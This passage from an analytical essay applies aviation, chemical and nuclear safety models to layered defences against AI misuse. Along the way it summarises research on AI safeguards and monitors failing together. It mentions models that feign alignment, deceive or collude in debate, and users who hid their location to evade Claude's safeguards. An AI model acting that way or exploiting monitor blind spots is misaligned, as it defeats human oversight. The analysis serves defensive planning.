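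On average, respondents agreed with Perneger's answer key on 15.3 of 23 points, whereas guessing would have given 11.5. He wrote the key himself, and nobody had established that the questionnaire was reliable or valid. The respondents were volunteers, who were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues, so their colleagues may well have understood the model less.

The 16 per cent matters most for AI misuse. People who think of a slice only as something that stops an error may leave out hospital care after a biological attack or rebuilding computers after a cyberattack. Those measures make up much of the defence that remains when a model-level safeguard is missing.

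In Perneger's survey, 89 per cent of respondents said they would make the system safer by plugging a hole, and 32 per cent by adding a slice. Perneger counted both answers as right, but an extra slice doesn't always help. Reason wrote in 1990 that elaborate defences make a system opaque to the people who run it. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a paper on an MIT website about system safety, cites the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, which came close to a meltdown in 1966 after a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant.

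The Swiss cheese model can't provide a number for the risk. Calculating one would require a failure rate for each layer of defence and evidence about whether the layers fail together. James Reason accepted that no experiment could refute the model and said he had never intended it as a scientific model of that kind. The model also has holes lining up largely by chance, whereas an attacker looks for them.

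The model supports looking for latent conditions before anything goes wrong. A hospital can find out whether anyone has restored its systems from the backups, and a DNA supplier can ask whether the staff who review suspicious orders have enough time to read them. Neither check requires estimating a probability. Reason cautioned that his theory would be of little use if people could identify latent failures only after an accident, but aviation has a long record of finding them earlier.

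### How airlines learn from near misses

In the mid-1970s a Boeing 747 was descending through cloud towards Nairobi. Air traffic control cleared it to "seven five zero zero" feet, but the co-pilot heard "five zero zero zero" and set the autopilot to level out at 5,000 feet. The airfield is unusually high, so 5,000 feet was about 300 feet below ground level. When the aircraft came out of the cloud, the crew saw the ground just over 200 feet beneath them, and the captain reacted in time. There was no crash to prompt an inquiry, but the same misunderstanding could have killed hundreds of people on another day.

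Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, tells this story in a chapter that also explains how to persuade people to report such events. He names five conditions:

- as much protection from discipline as is practicable
- confidentiality
- separation of the people who collect reports from those who can punish
- quick and useful feedback
- a form that is easy to complete

The Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States meets these conditions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can punish pilots, so they send their reports to the space agency NASA, which can't. NASA's staff telephone the person who sent the report, remove identifying details and destroy the original. They don't rely on fully anonymous reports, because analysts couldn't question the sender and managers might dismiss the reports as the work of troublemakers.

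A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no violations on record in the previous five years. NASA's reporting system received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 30,000 in 1995. If a report reveals a continuing danger, such as an incorrect chart, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. In 1994, 65 per cent of its alerts and notices drew a response.

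In British Airways' own system, crews had to put their names on safety reports, but the airline promised discipline only if someone took a risk that no reasonably prudent colleague would have taken. The airline also scanned flight recorders for unusual events, which didn't depend on crews reporting them. If an event was serious, a union representative discussed it with the crew without identifying them to managers.

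Safety reports at British Airways more than trebled between 1990 and 1995. Reports in the two most serious risk categories fell by two-thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995. That is encouraging, though the airline assigned the categories itself and reporting may not have caused the fall. Collecting reports does not seem to be enough if staff don't know what to look for. In a Swedish study of ordinary workplace accidents, which Reason also cites, a reporting scheme produced more suggestions from staff but no significant drop in accidents. After staff learned to recognise important incidents, injuries became 56 per cent less severe, but accidents remained as frequent.

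### Investigation and the single-failure rule

Accidents get more attention than near misses. Helmreich (2000) notes in *On error management* that air accidents are rare, highly visible and often very deadly, which leads to exhaustive investigations, public reports and remedies. Under international rules, investigators' sole aim is to prevent further accidents, and they work separately from anyone who assigns blame. They also need to be independent of the regulator, whose own decisions may have contributed to the accident.

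Investigators generally recommend changes, and the regulator can make them compulsory through an airworthiness directive, an order that binds every operator of a given type of aircraft. A fault in one aircraft can therefore lead to repairs across the fleet.

Regulators also try to keep dangerous designs out of service. Under European and American certification rules for large airliners, a catastrophic failure condition (roughly, one that would destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people on board) must be extremely improbable. Regulators usually interpret this as no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The condition also must not result from a single failure, so if one failed sensor could bring down an aircraft, the manufacturer can't win approval by showing that the sensor hardly ever breaks.

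Several of these defences failed before the crash of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, fell into the sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

The latent conditions went back years. Boeing had designed MCAS to act on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction within seconds, so it didn't rate such a malfunction as catastrophic. As a result, the single-failure rule didn't prohibit the design. The pilots' manuals didn't describe MCAS. The warning meant to appear when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on this aircraft.

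The day before the crash, mechanics fitted a second-hand replacement sensor that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly. Investigators could not establish that anyone had tested it properly after fitting. On that evening's flight the software pushed the nose down in the same way, but the crew switched off the motor it was using and landed safely. The crew's log entry on this near miss left out some of the most important symptoms, so the mechanics didn't find the cause, and the aircraft took off again the next morning.

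The fleet-wide correction failed too. In November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to their flight manuals but left MCAS unchanged. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar malfunction, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the fleet, and the aircraft returned to service only after Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors.

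As Reason's model predicts, the first crash might not have happened if any one of several defences had worked. But the holes didn't all appear independently. Boeing's assumption about pilots affected the safety rating, and the rating allowed the company to rely on a single sensor. Leveson and Dekker thought people would miss this kind of interaction if they looked at the slices one by one.

### Can people report AI misuse in the same way?

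Aviation's reporting systems depend on people who want every flight to arrive safely. A pilot who has misheard an altitude wants colleagues to avoid the same mistake, but someone who tries to misuse AI hides the attempt and has no incentive to report it if it fails. The protection that aviation offers to people who report incidents also excludes such cases. NASA's staff screen out reports of criminal behaviour, and Reason treats sabotage, in which someone intends both the act and the damage, as probably beyond what an organisation can deal with internally.

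The staff who run the defences generally want them to work, but they make ordinary mistakes. An employee of a DNA supplier might approve an order without reading it properly. An engineer at an AI company might turn off a filter for maintenance and forget to turn it on again. Each would know about a hole that outsiders can't see, but might keep quiet for fear of dismissal. Confidential reporting could work for them much as it does for pilots, provided the body receiving the reports couldn't punish them. The reports would reveal latent conditions in the defences, though they might reveal little about attackers.

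Developers of closed models can search their usage records for attempted misuse, much as British Airways scanned its flight recorders, without relying on people to report their own actions. This method doesn't cover open-weight models running on private computers, because they send no such records to their developers.

Some AI developers publish reports on the misuse they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and spyware sellers. The report covers seven kinds of harm, with 37 pages on cyber operations and ten on biological misuse. For the cyber cases, Anthropic compares the speed, scale and depth of each group's operations to try to judge how much more harm the group caused with AI than it would have without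 it.

Anthropic's published cases are useful evidence that misuse happens and of how it is changing, but they can't show how often it happens. Anthropic chose them because they were notable and novel, and says they aren't typical. News coverage narrows the selection further. In *Anthropic report*, an article for the news site Axios, Basu (2026) picked out five uses for "war, spying and repression", including an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to help target American naval forces. Pilots' reports don't measure how often errors happen either, because filing is voluntary. But NASA receives reports from crews at many airlines, whereas a developer decides which of its own cases to disclose.

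Anthropic's separate analysis of the activity of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 is less dramatic but may be more useful for finding patterns. It concluded that the most dangerous users were distinguished by how they organised the work, and no longer by technical skill. The company then updated its detection systems. In Reason's terms, each account is a "token" and the pattern behind it is a "type", and he thought that safety improved mainly when people acted on types. Closing an account stops one user for a while, but better detection can catch others who work in a similar way. The sample leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to notice.

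Publishing the details of an incident is also riskier than in aviation. An airline can warn everyone about a confusing chart without making a crash more likely, whereas a full account of how someone got past a safeguard could help the next person do it. Developers can give the public a summary and send the details to those who can act on them. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where it considers this appropriate. But people who see only the summary can't check the analysis or learn much from it. The choice is even harder for open-weight models because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so disclosure helps defenders only if they can strengthen another layer.

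Unlike airworthiness directives, threat reports also aren't binding. A developer can correct its own service, but it can't order a competitor to fix the same weakness or a hospital to update its computers. The reports don't replace independent investigation either, because the company that describes a failure may have caused it.

After a summit with China in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI between the two countries and a channel for AI incidents. If an attack in one country relied on a model from the other, officials could use the channel to pass on a warning quickly. It wouldn't replace a near-miss reporting system, because an engineer who had left a filter switched off would still need somewhere safe to report it, and somebody would still have to compare that report with hundreds of others.

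The single-failure rule is easier to apply to AI misuse because it doesn't require a record of past attempts. Nobody can show that a catastrophic attack will happen less than once in a given number of years, but planners can assume that a model's safeguards have failed and ask what else would prevent a catastrophe. If nothing would, the arrangement fails the test, however good the safeguards are. With an open-weight model, planners should expect some users to remove the safeguards.

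They would also have to avoid Boeing's mistake of relying on a response that nobody had tested properly. An AI developer might release a model on the assumption that DNA suppliers will catch dangerous orders, while a supplier might relax its checks on the assumption that AI models refuse dangerous requests. Each would be relying on a defence that the other had weakened.

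## Process safety: when layers count as independent

Chemical engineers use layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, to guard against mistakes like Boeing's. They follow one path to an accident, estimate how often it would begin, and give credit only to safeguards that meet stated conditions. Companies find independence the hardest of these conditions to show. A company that counts two connected safeguards as separate will think it is much safer than it is.

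### How the calculation works

Companies developed layer of protection analysis (LOPA) during the 1990s as a quick alternative to a full risk analysis. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, published the first book on the method in 2001. Analysts work in rough powers of ten and choose cautious figures.

An analyst picks a harmful outcome and a sequence of events that could lead to it, beginning with an initiating event such as a stuck valve. The next step is to estimate how often that event happens and to look for independent protection layers, meaning safeguards that work whatever caused the event and whether or not any other layer has failed. Each layer has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when the plant needs it. The frequency of harm is the product of these numbers:

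*F* = *f* × *P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*ₙ

Here *f* is the yearly frequency of the initiating event, each *P* is one layer's probability of failure on demand, and *F* is the yearly frequency of harm. If *F* is above the company's limit, the company has to add a layer or improve one. Analysts may also multiply by "conditional modifiers", such as the chance that leaking vapour ignites or that someone is nearby.

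The formula requires engineers to estimate how likely each layer is to fail. If an engineer gives an alarm a failure probability of 0.01, an inspector can challenge that figure. In AI security, by contrast, "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes.

### Seven conditions for credit

CCPS lists seven attributes that a safeguard needs to count as an independent protection layer. The table explains them using the example of an alarm that warns an operator when a tank is nearly full.

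| Attribute | What it requires | A question about the tank alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The layer works whatever started the event and whichever other layers have failed | Does the alarm have its own sensor? |
| Functionality | The layer can stop this particular event in time | Can the operator close the valve before the tank overflows? |
| Integrity | The layer's design and upkeep justify the risk reduction that the company claims | Does the claimed figure cover the sensor, the operator and the valve? |
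| Reliability | The layer performs as intended, under the expected conditions, for a stated period | Will the sensor still work in freezing weather, months after its last test? |
| Auditability | Somebody can inspect and test the layer and check the records | Do the records show when staff last tested the alarm? |
| Access security | People without authority can't alter the layer or switch it off | Can anyone passing the panel silence the alarm? |
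| Management of change | Somebody reviews and approves each change before it takes effect | Who has to agree before staff raise the alarm level? |

A layer must also include everything needed to stop the accident. A sensor and a siren prevent a tank from overflowing only if somebody hears the siren and closes a working valve, so the layer's failure probability has to account for the sensor, the siren, the person and the valve together.

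A layer must be independent of the initiating event as well as of the other layers. If the accident begins when the tank's gauge fails, an alarm that uses the same gauge earns no credit. Likewise, refusal training, a model-level safeguard, earns no credit if the sequence begins with somebody running a downloaded model whose safeguards have been removed. It may still earn some if the sequence begins with a person using a closed model. Analysts would need to calculate the two cases separately, because an average would not describe either one accurately.

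### What one shared sensor does

Suppose that a tank of toxic liquid stands beside a river. All the figures in this example are invented. About once in ten years, a fault in the filling controls would make the tank overflow. Three layers protect the river: an alarm that prompts an operator to stop the pump, a valve that shuts automatically, and a wall around the tank that holds spilled liquid. The alarm fails with probability 0.1, the valve with probability 0.01 and the wall with probability 0.1. If the layers are independent, the yearly frequency with which the liquid reaches the river is

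0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or once in 100,000 years.

Now suppose that the alarm and the valve use the same level sensor, which fails with probability 0.005. The stated figures for the alarm and the valve already include this possibility, so neither looks any worse than before. But a failed sensor disables both. When the sensor works, the rest of the alarm fails with probability 0.0955 and the rest of the valve system with probability 0.0050. The chance of losing both layers is therefore

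0.005 + (0.995 × 0.0955 × 0.0050) ≈ 0.0055

If the alarm and the valve failed independently, the probability of both failing would be 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. With the event frequency and the wall included, the liquid reaches the river about 5.5 times in 100,000 years, so the company's estimate was too low by a factor of 5.5. Separate tests of the alarm and the valve wouldn't reveal the error, because each would fail as often as the company says.

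Better maintenance of everything except the sensor would hardly help, because the frequency would still be 5 in 100,000 even if the rest of the alarm and the rest of the valve system never failed. Giving the valve a separate sensor of the same quality would bring the frequency back to 1 in 100,000, if the two sensors didn't fail together.

Often nobody knows exactly what two layers share, but it may be possible to measure how often they fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply a general formula to pairs of AI safeguards:

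*P*(both fail) = *P*₁*P*₂ + *ρ*√(*P*₁(1 − *P*₁)*P*₂(1 − *P*₂))

The symbol *ρ* is the correlation between the two layers' failures, which is zero if they are unrelated. For the alarm and the valve with the shared sensor, *ρ* is 0.15. Most people would call that a weak correlation, but it makes the risk of both layers failing 5.5 times greater, because the chance of both failing by coincidence is so small.

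### What reviewers found after Buncefield

In December 2005 petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, for about 26 minutes before the vapour exploded. The blast injured more than 40 people. The tank had a gauge and a separate switch that should have stopped the filling, but the gauge had stuck and the switch didn't work.

Investigators called on the industry to assess its overfill protection by agreed methods, and many companies chose Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, passed 15 of the resulting studies to its laboratory. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined seven of them in detail and collected figures from all 15.

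Many of the studies failed to show that their layers were independent. Two layers often appeared to share a level gauge or the small computer that processed its signal. The operators who had to respond to alarms commonly had other tasks as well. One study counted the same gauge both as a cause of the accident and as a protection against it. Some analysts counted low staffing twice, first to argue that nobody would be near the explosion and again to argue that it would kill few people.

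Five of the 15 studies gave two layers the same failure probability, 0.19, and multiplied the two to get about 0.036 for both failing. If the same distracted operator caused every failure of both layers, the correct figure would be 0.19, about five times higher. The true value was probably in between, but nobody could tell from the studies where it fell.

The input estimates for the total frequency of initiating events ranged from about once in 4,000 years to nearly 12 times a year. Some of this gap may be real, because depots receive fuel at different rates, and some may arise because analysts defined the events differently. Only one study checked how far its conclusion depended on its assumptions.

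Chambers and colleagues accepted the companies' descriptions as given, so their findings concern the quality of the analysis, not the condition of the tanks. Eleven of the 15 studies recommended a better system for preventing overfills, which the reviewers thought was a good position to take given the weaknesses in the calculations.

The regulator issued guidance and asked for new studies, but similar errors recurred. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, describe a depot where one operator read the gauge and a second confirmed the level by dipping the tank. The company assumed that each would make a mistake once in 1,000 times and multiplied the two probabilities to get one in a million. HSE's specialists considered an error rate of 1 in 1,000 very low even for one operator. They also expected colleagues on the same site to influence each other. An operator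 who knows that a colleague has already read the gauge may look less carefully, so a second check sometimes adds almost nothing.

Data sources can be connected in the same way. Chambers and Pearson warn that when two sources give exactly the same failure rate, one has probably copied it from the other. One engineer told them that his company had a record of its error rates, but he didn't know where the rates came from, only that the company had always used them.

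The standard that governs these systems allows two layers to share a part if the part is much more reliable than the rest of each layer. Chambers and Pearson thought this was difficult to demonstrate. In the invented tank example, the sensor was 20 times more reliable than the alarm as a whole but only twice as reliable as the valve, which is why sharing it weakened the protection so much.

### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

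Common-cause failure is the failure of several layers from a single cause, and it can happen even when the layers have no parts in common. Two pumps may fail together because one factory made both with the same defect, because one technician set both wrongly, or because both stand in a basement that floods. An engineer looking for such failures therefore has to ask both what could go wrong and what connects the pumps, such as their design, maintenance or location.

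An analyst who knows about a shared sensor can include it directly in the calculation. In IAEA guidance, estimates of common-cause failure cover connections that analysts think may matter but haven't explicitly included in their plant model.

The simplest estimate uses a beta factor, written *β*. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*, a guide from a maker of reliability software, explains it as the share of a component's failures that comes from common causes. Suppose that two identical pumps each fail with probability *p* = 0.01, and that *β* is 0.1 (again, the figures are invented). A tenth of each pump's failures then affect both pumps at once, and the chance of losing both is

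*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

Independent pumps would fail together only once in 10,000 demands, about a tenth as often. A third identical pump would make little difference, because the shared cause would disable it too. The chance of losing all three would still be about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 1,000,000 if they were independent. Once shared causes account for most joint failures, reducing *β* improves safety far more than adding another identical pump.

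Engineers estimate *β* from records of past failures or from judgement about how similar the components are. More elaborate models allow for a cause that disables only some components. But none of these methods gives a reliable figure for a shared cause that nobody has thought of or that has hardly ever occurred.

### One flood at Fukushima

Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had several sources of electricity for its safety systems. It normally drew power from the grid. If the grid failed, diesel generators would start, and batteries could run essential instruments and controls. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) describes how the plant lost almost all of these sources within an hour.

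On 11 March 2011 an earthquake brought down a transmission tower and damaged a substation, which cut the plant off from the grid. The three operating reactors shut down automatically, and the diesel generators started within about a minute. So far the layers had worked as designed.

A tsunami began to reach the plant about 41 minutes after the earthquake. The water damaged pumps, electrical panels, batteries and generators. Within five minutes, five of the six units had lost their main electricity supply, and three of those soon lost battery power too. Operators worked by torchlight, using procedures written for working instruments, and staff took batteries out of vehicles to get readings. Multiplying the failure rates of the generators, panels and batteries would have greatly underestimated the chance of losing them all, because a flood that reached one was likely to reach the others.

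Some of the connections were hard to see in advance. Unit 1 had isolation condensers, which can cool a reactor without pumps, but a safety feature automatically closed their valves when the power failed. The operators at first assumed the condensers were still cooling the reactor because the indicators that would have shown otherwise were not working.

The disaster also weakened the emergency response outside the plant. Damaged roads and heavy traffic kept staff from reaching the emergency centre about five kilometres away, and all its communications except a satellite link failed. Radiation then forced those who had arrived to leave. Beliefs were also a common cause of failure. *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was ‘Simply Unthinkable’, Says IAEA Fukushima Report* (Dalton, 2015) reports the agency's finding that plant operators assumed no accident of this size could happen and that regulators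 didn't challenge them. A regulator who shares the operator's assumption adds little protection if that assumption is wrong.

One generator at Unit 6 survived because it stood above the flood and was air-cooled. The *Accident Review* by TEPCO, the plant's owner, records that the tsunami also knocked out the seawater pumps, so a seawater-cooled generator might have been useless even on high ground. By the next morning workers had connected the surviving generator to Unit 5 as well.

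That generator shows why nuclear designers keep duplicate equipment apart (separation) and use different types (diversity). They need both because identical pumps can share a manufacturing fault even in separate rooms, and a flooded basement can disable every pump in it, whatever the type. Both measures cost money. For example, a plant with two kinds of pump needs two sets of spare parts and staff who can repair either kind.

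### Separate authors, similar mistakes

People can also introduce the same weakness into designs they produce separately. In the 1970s engineers proposed making software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting the programs vote on the answer. The proposal assumed that programs written separately would fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs.

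Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), an article on the software blog Shape of Code. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

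The students had made similar mistakes in the difficult parts of the problem. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot one of the ways three points can form a straight line. Programs from both universities shared failures, so physical separation hadn't prevented them.

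The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that they were useless. Supporters of the method objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused some of them of misdescribing the work.

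A recent replication supports the original result. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents that used models from several companies. Forty-eight of the programs passed the initial tests. When these were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs used the same wrong shortcut for a circle problem, even though different agents had written them in different programming languages.

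Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which caused more than half of all the individual failures. Voting works well against an isolated error but can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that for systems that must almost never fail, no practical test would last long enough to show that two programs fail independently. A designer therefore has to argue for independence by examining what the layers share, and may overlook something.

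### Do AI safeguards share failure modes?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, also ask whether techniques for making AI systems safe fail independently. If ten equally reliable techniques always failed together, nine of them would add no protection.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as AI abilities advancing very far or very suddenly, or a model pretending to share its developers' aims. Three inexpensive techniques, all of which train a model on feedback or examples from people or other AI systems, shared almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven could fail if a model learned to behave well in training but not in new situations.

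Some techniques complemented each other. In "debate", two AI systems argue before a human judge, which might expose a model that hides its real aims, but the two systems could collude. "Representation engineering" alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. It involves only one system, so collusion isn't a problem, but a deceptive model might defeat it. Dung and Mai concluded that the two techniques together might cover nearly all of the seven conditions, if developers can get debate to work in practice.

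The comparison is a good checklist but a poor measure of risk. Dung and Mai reached their verdicts by argument and call the analysis exploratory. They count a condition as a failure mode if it gives a technique a "non-negligible chance" of failing, so two techniques that share a failure mode might fail together often or hardly ever. They also focus mainly on AI that works against its developers' wishes, whereas a misused model may do exactly what its user asks.

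Part of the argument does apply to misuse. If the people whose ratings guide refusal training don't recognise a dangerous request, they could teach a model to answer it. A content filter built from the same ratings might have the same gap. Refusal training, adversarial training and unlearning all act on the same weights, so counting them as three independent layers in an open-weight model would be rash.

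Using AI models from different suppliers isn't enough to make their errors independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern continues, models will get better at checking each other's work overall as they become more accurate, but worse at catching the errors that remain.

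AI forecasters also make correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one reason. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents using the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. As with the two operators at the fuel depot, ten copies of a model reviewing a suspicious order would not count as ten independent checks.

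Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, cautions against overinterpreting such figures. If some questions are easier than others, two models will tend to succeed and fail on the same ones even if neither influences the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed had this problem when testing seven safeguards on open-weight models. The safeguards weren't independent, but much of the overlap reflected how readily the model would produce each kind of harmful answer in the first place. They couldn't show that any particular pair shared a weakness.

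The distinction matters to someone trying to improve the safeguards, but it doesn't reduce the risk. In an invented example, two filters each miss 1 per cent of easy cases and 50 per cent of hard ones, and one case in ten is hard. Within each group, their mistakes are unrelated. Each filter misses 5.9 per cent of cases overall, so multiplying the two rates suggests that about 0.35 per cent of cases will get past both. The actual figure is about 2.5 per cent, seven times as many, and nearly all of those cases are hard. Replacing one filter with an equally good one of a different design wouldn't help unless the new filter handled the hard cases better. Knight and Leveson made the same point about their programs, which was that joint failures matter to the user whatever their cause.

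In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), analysts who count a plant's ordinary control system as a protection layer may credit it with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. Planners could likewise treat all the safeguards around a closed model as one layer with limited credit, unless the developer has good evidence that the safeguards fail independently. This might undervalue a well-designed set of safeguards, but it would put the burden of proof on the developer, which has the test results.

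### Shared causes outside the model

Societal layers differ from each other much more than the safeguards around one model do. A content filter and a hospital's stock of antibiotics, for example, have almost nothing in common. But layers can still be connected if they use the same information, suppliers or technology.

A shared list of hazards can make layers of defence less independent. If many DNA suppliers and an AI developer's filter all use the same list of dangerous organisms, they will all miss any organism that isn't on it. Adding a check that doesn't use the list, such as confirming who the customer is, makes more sense than having every company write its own list. Small firms might do it badly, and a common list gives everyone the benefit of each correction.

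Defences that look separate on an organisation chart may not be independent if they share a supplier. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers the case where similar AI models write software, defend it and test it. The defending and testing models could both miss a flaw introduced by the first model because they share its blind spot. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that buying the models from three companies would only partly help. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites research in which models that shared more errors were worse at overseeing one another. A human reviewer or a simple fixed rule that catches different mistakes may add more protection than a second AI model, even if it is less accurate on average.

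A more capable AI model could weaken several defences at once, even if they share no parts. Suppose the tank example's invented figures now describe an attack and three defences, and a new model doubles both the number of attempts and each defence's chance of failing. The frequency of harm would rise sixteenfold, from 1 in 100,000 a year to 16 in 100,000. The defences might still be independent of one another on any given day, but an estimate that used figures from before the model's release would be too low.

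The same model could also help defenders. If it halved all four numbers, the frequency would fall to a sixteenth. The outcome depends on which side uses it sooner and on the kind of defence. A filter that has to recognise harmful requests may do worse against a person with a better model, but a hospital can restore its records from an offline copy however capable the attacker's model was.

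## Attackers who adapt to the defences

The flood at Fukushima didn't seek out the plant's generators, but a person planning an attack might. This difference is the main objection to borrowing design rules from industries that guard against accidents. The argument runs as follows:

- Accident models treat failures as unplanned.
- An attacker observes the defences, chooses where to strike and can try again after failing.
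- Failure probabilities from past events therefore don't describe the next attack.

The point about accident models applies to their arithmetic, as in the tank example, where the valve fails once in a hundred demands whether or not anybody wants a spill. But several design rules don't depend on why a layer fails. An engineer applying aviation's single-failure rule assumes that a sensor is wrong and works out what happens next, which is the same if somebody has tampered with it. Nuclear designers prepare for the most demanding accident in each group, which is close to what an attacker would pick.

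### What attackers know and can afford

Some people who misuse AI seem to adapt to its safeguards. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) notes that Anthropic has reported five cases of people hiding which country they were in when they sought Claude's help to enhance pathogens or toxins. They apparently expected their location to count against them. Anthropic detected these cases, but nobody knows how many others went undetected.

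Attackers who adapt still have limited knowledge and time, and defence plans should reflect that. They see most defences from outside, and may not know whether a supplier checks every order or one in ten. Accomplices can reveal the plan, and money spent on one attempt isn't available for the next. Lone attackers, terrorists and apocalyptic groups have attempted biological attacks, but with limited success because the weapons are so complex to build and use, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2024). *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of research on the balance between attack and defence, lists one advantage defenders still have, which is that they can work openly and with more money while attackers have to work in secret.

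These limits may be loosening. The introduction to *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, an interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange, accepts that the need for hands-on laboratory skill has held attackers back so far, but says this reassurance has been crumbling since 2025. In *Biosecurity Strategy*, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) point to AI models that outperform experts on tests of laboratory troubleshooting. Such tests probably overstate the change, because they measure the quality of advice and not the manual skill needed to carry it out. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, are more sceptical and call much current discussion of unconventional weapons fantastical. They have a point, since planners who assume that attackers have every conceivable ability will conclude that no defence is worth buying.

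The chance to try again matters most when failure costs nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that each attempt to get past a defence succeeds 2 per cent of the time. Someone who can make 100 attempts unnoticed has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so a layer that sounds 98 per cent reliable gives little protection. Now suppose that each failed attempt also carries a 10 per cent chance of capture, which ends the attempts. If *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *q* the chance that a failed one leads to capture, the chance of ever succeeding is

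*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

or about 17 per cent, however long the attacker persists. The defence itself is no stronger than before. The formula assumes that every attempt is alike, whereas a real attacker learns from failures, so 17 per cent is on the low side. But the risk of capture makes learning expensive too. Someone who tests a model on a private computer fails unseen, while a person who places orders with a supplier or probes a monitored network may leave a trace each time.

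### The dispute over terrorism risk analysis

Risk analysts have already argued at length about whether accident methods work against people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the new US Department of Homeland Security had to divide its money among a vast number of possible targets. National laboratories proposed probabilistic risk assessment, a method that originated in the study of reactor accidents, and the department came to use a simple product:

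Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that someone attacks a target, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds if it happens, and consequence is the harm from a successful attack. This has the same structure as the chemical industry's formula, with the attack as the initiating event.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the three numbers are subjective, that scores for separate targets don't add up to a total, and that a ranking of targets doesn't show how to divide a budget. The formula also ignores correlations among the three numbers. For example, if a warehouse has a guard on half of all nights, and a burglar would succeed on 10 per cent of guarded nights and 90 per cent of unguarded ones, its average vulnerability is 50 per cent. But a burglar who watches the building and comes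 only when the guard is away will succeed 90 per cent of the time. Cox preferred "two-level" models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each defence and then chooses the defence that gives the defender the best outcome.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, whether it concerns an attack, an earthquake or an equipment failure. They considered expected harm a useful first indicator of risk. A later version of the paper, published as a book chapter, opens with a remark by Michael Chertoff, a former head of the department, that officials must identify and prioritise risks and then spend cost-effectively. A department that refuses to estimate probabilities still has to divide its budget, and that division will imply a ranking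 of risks.

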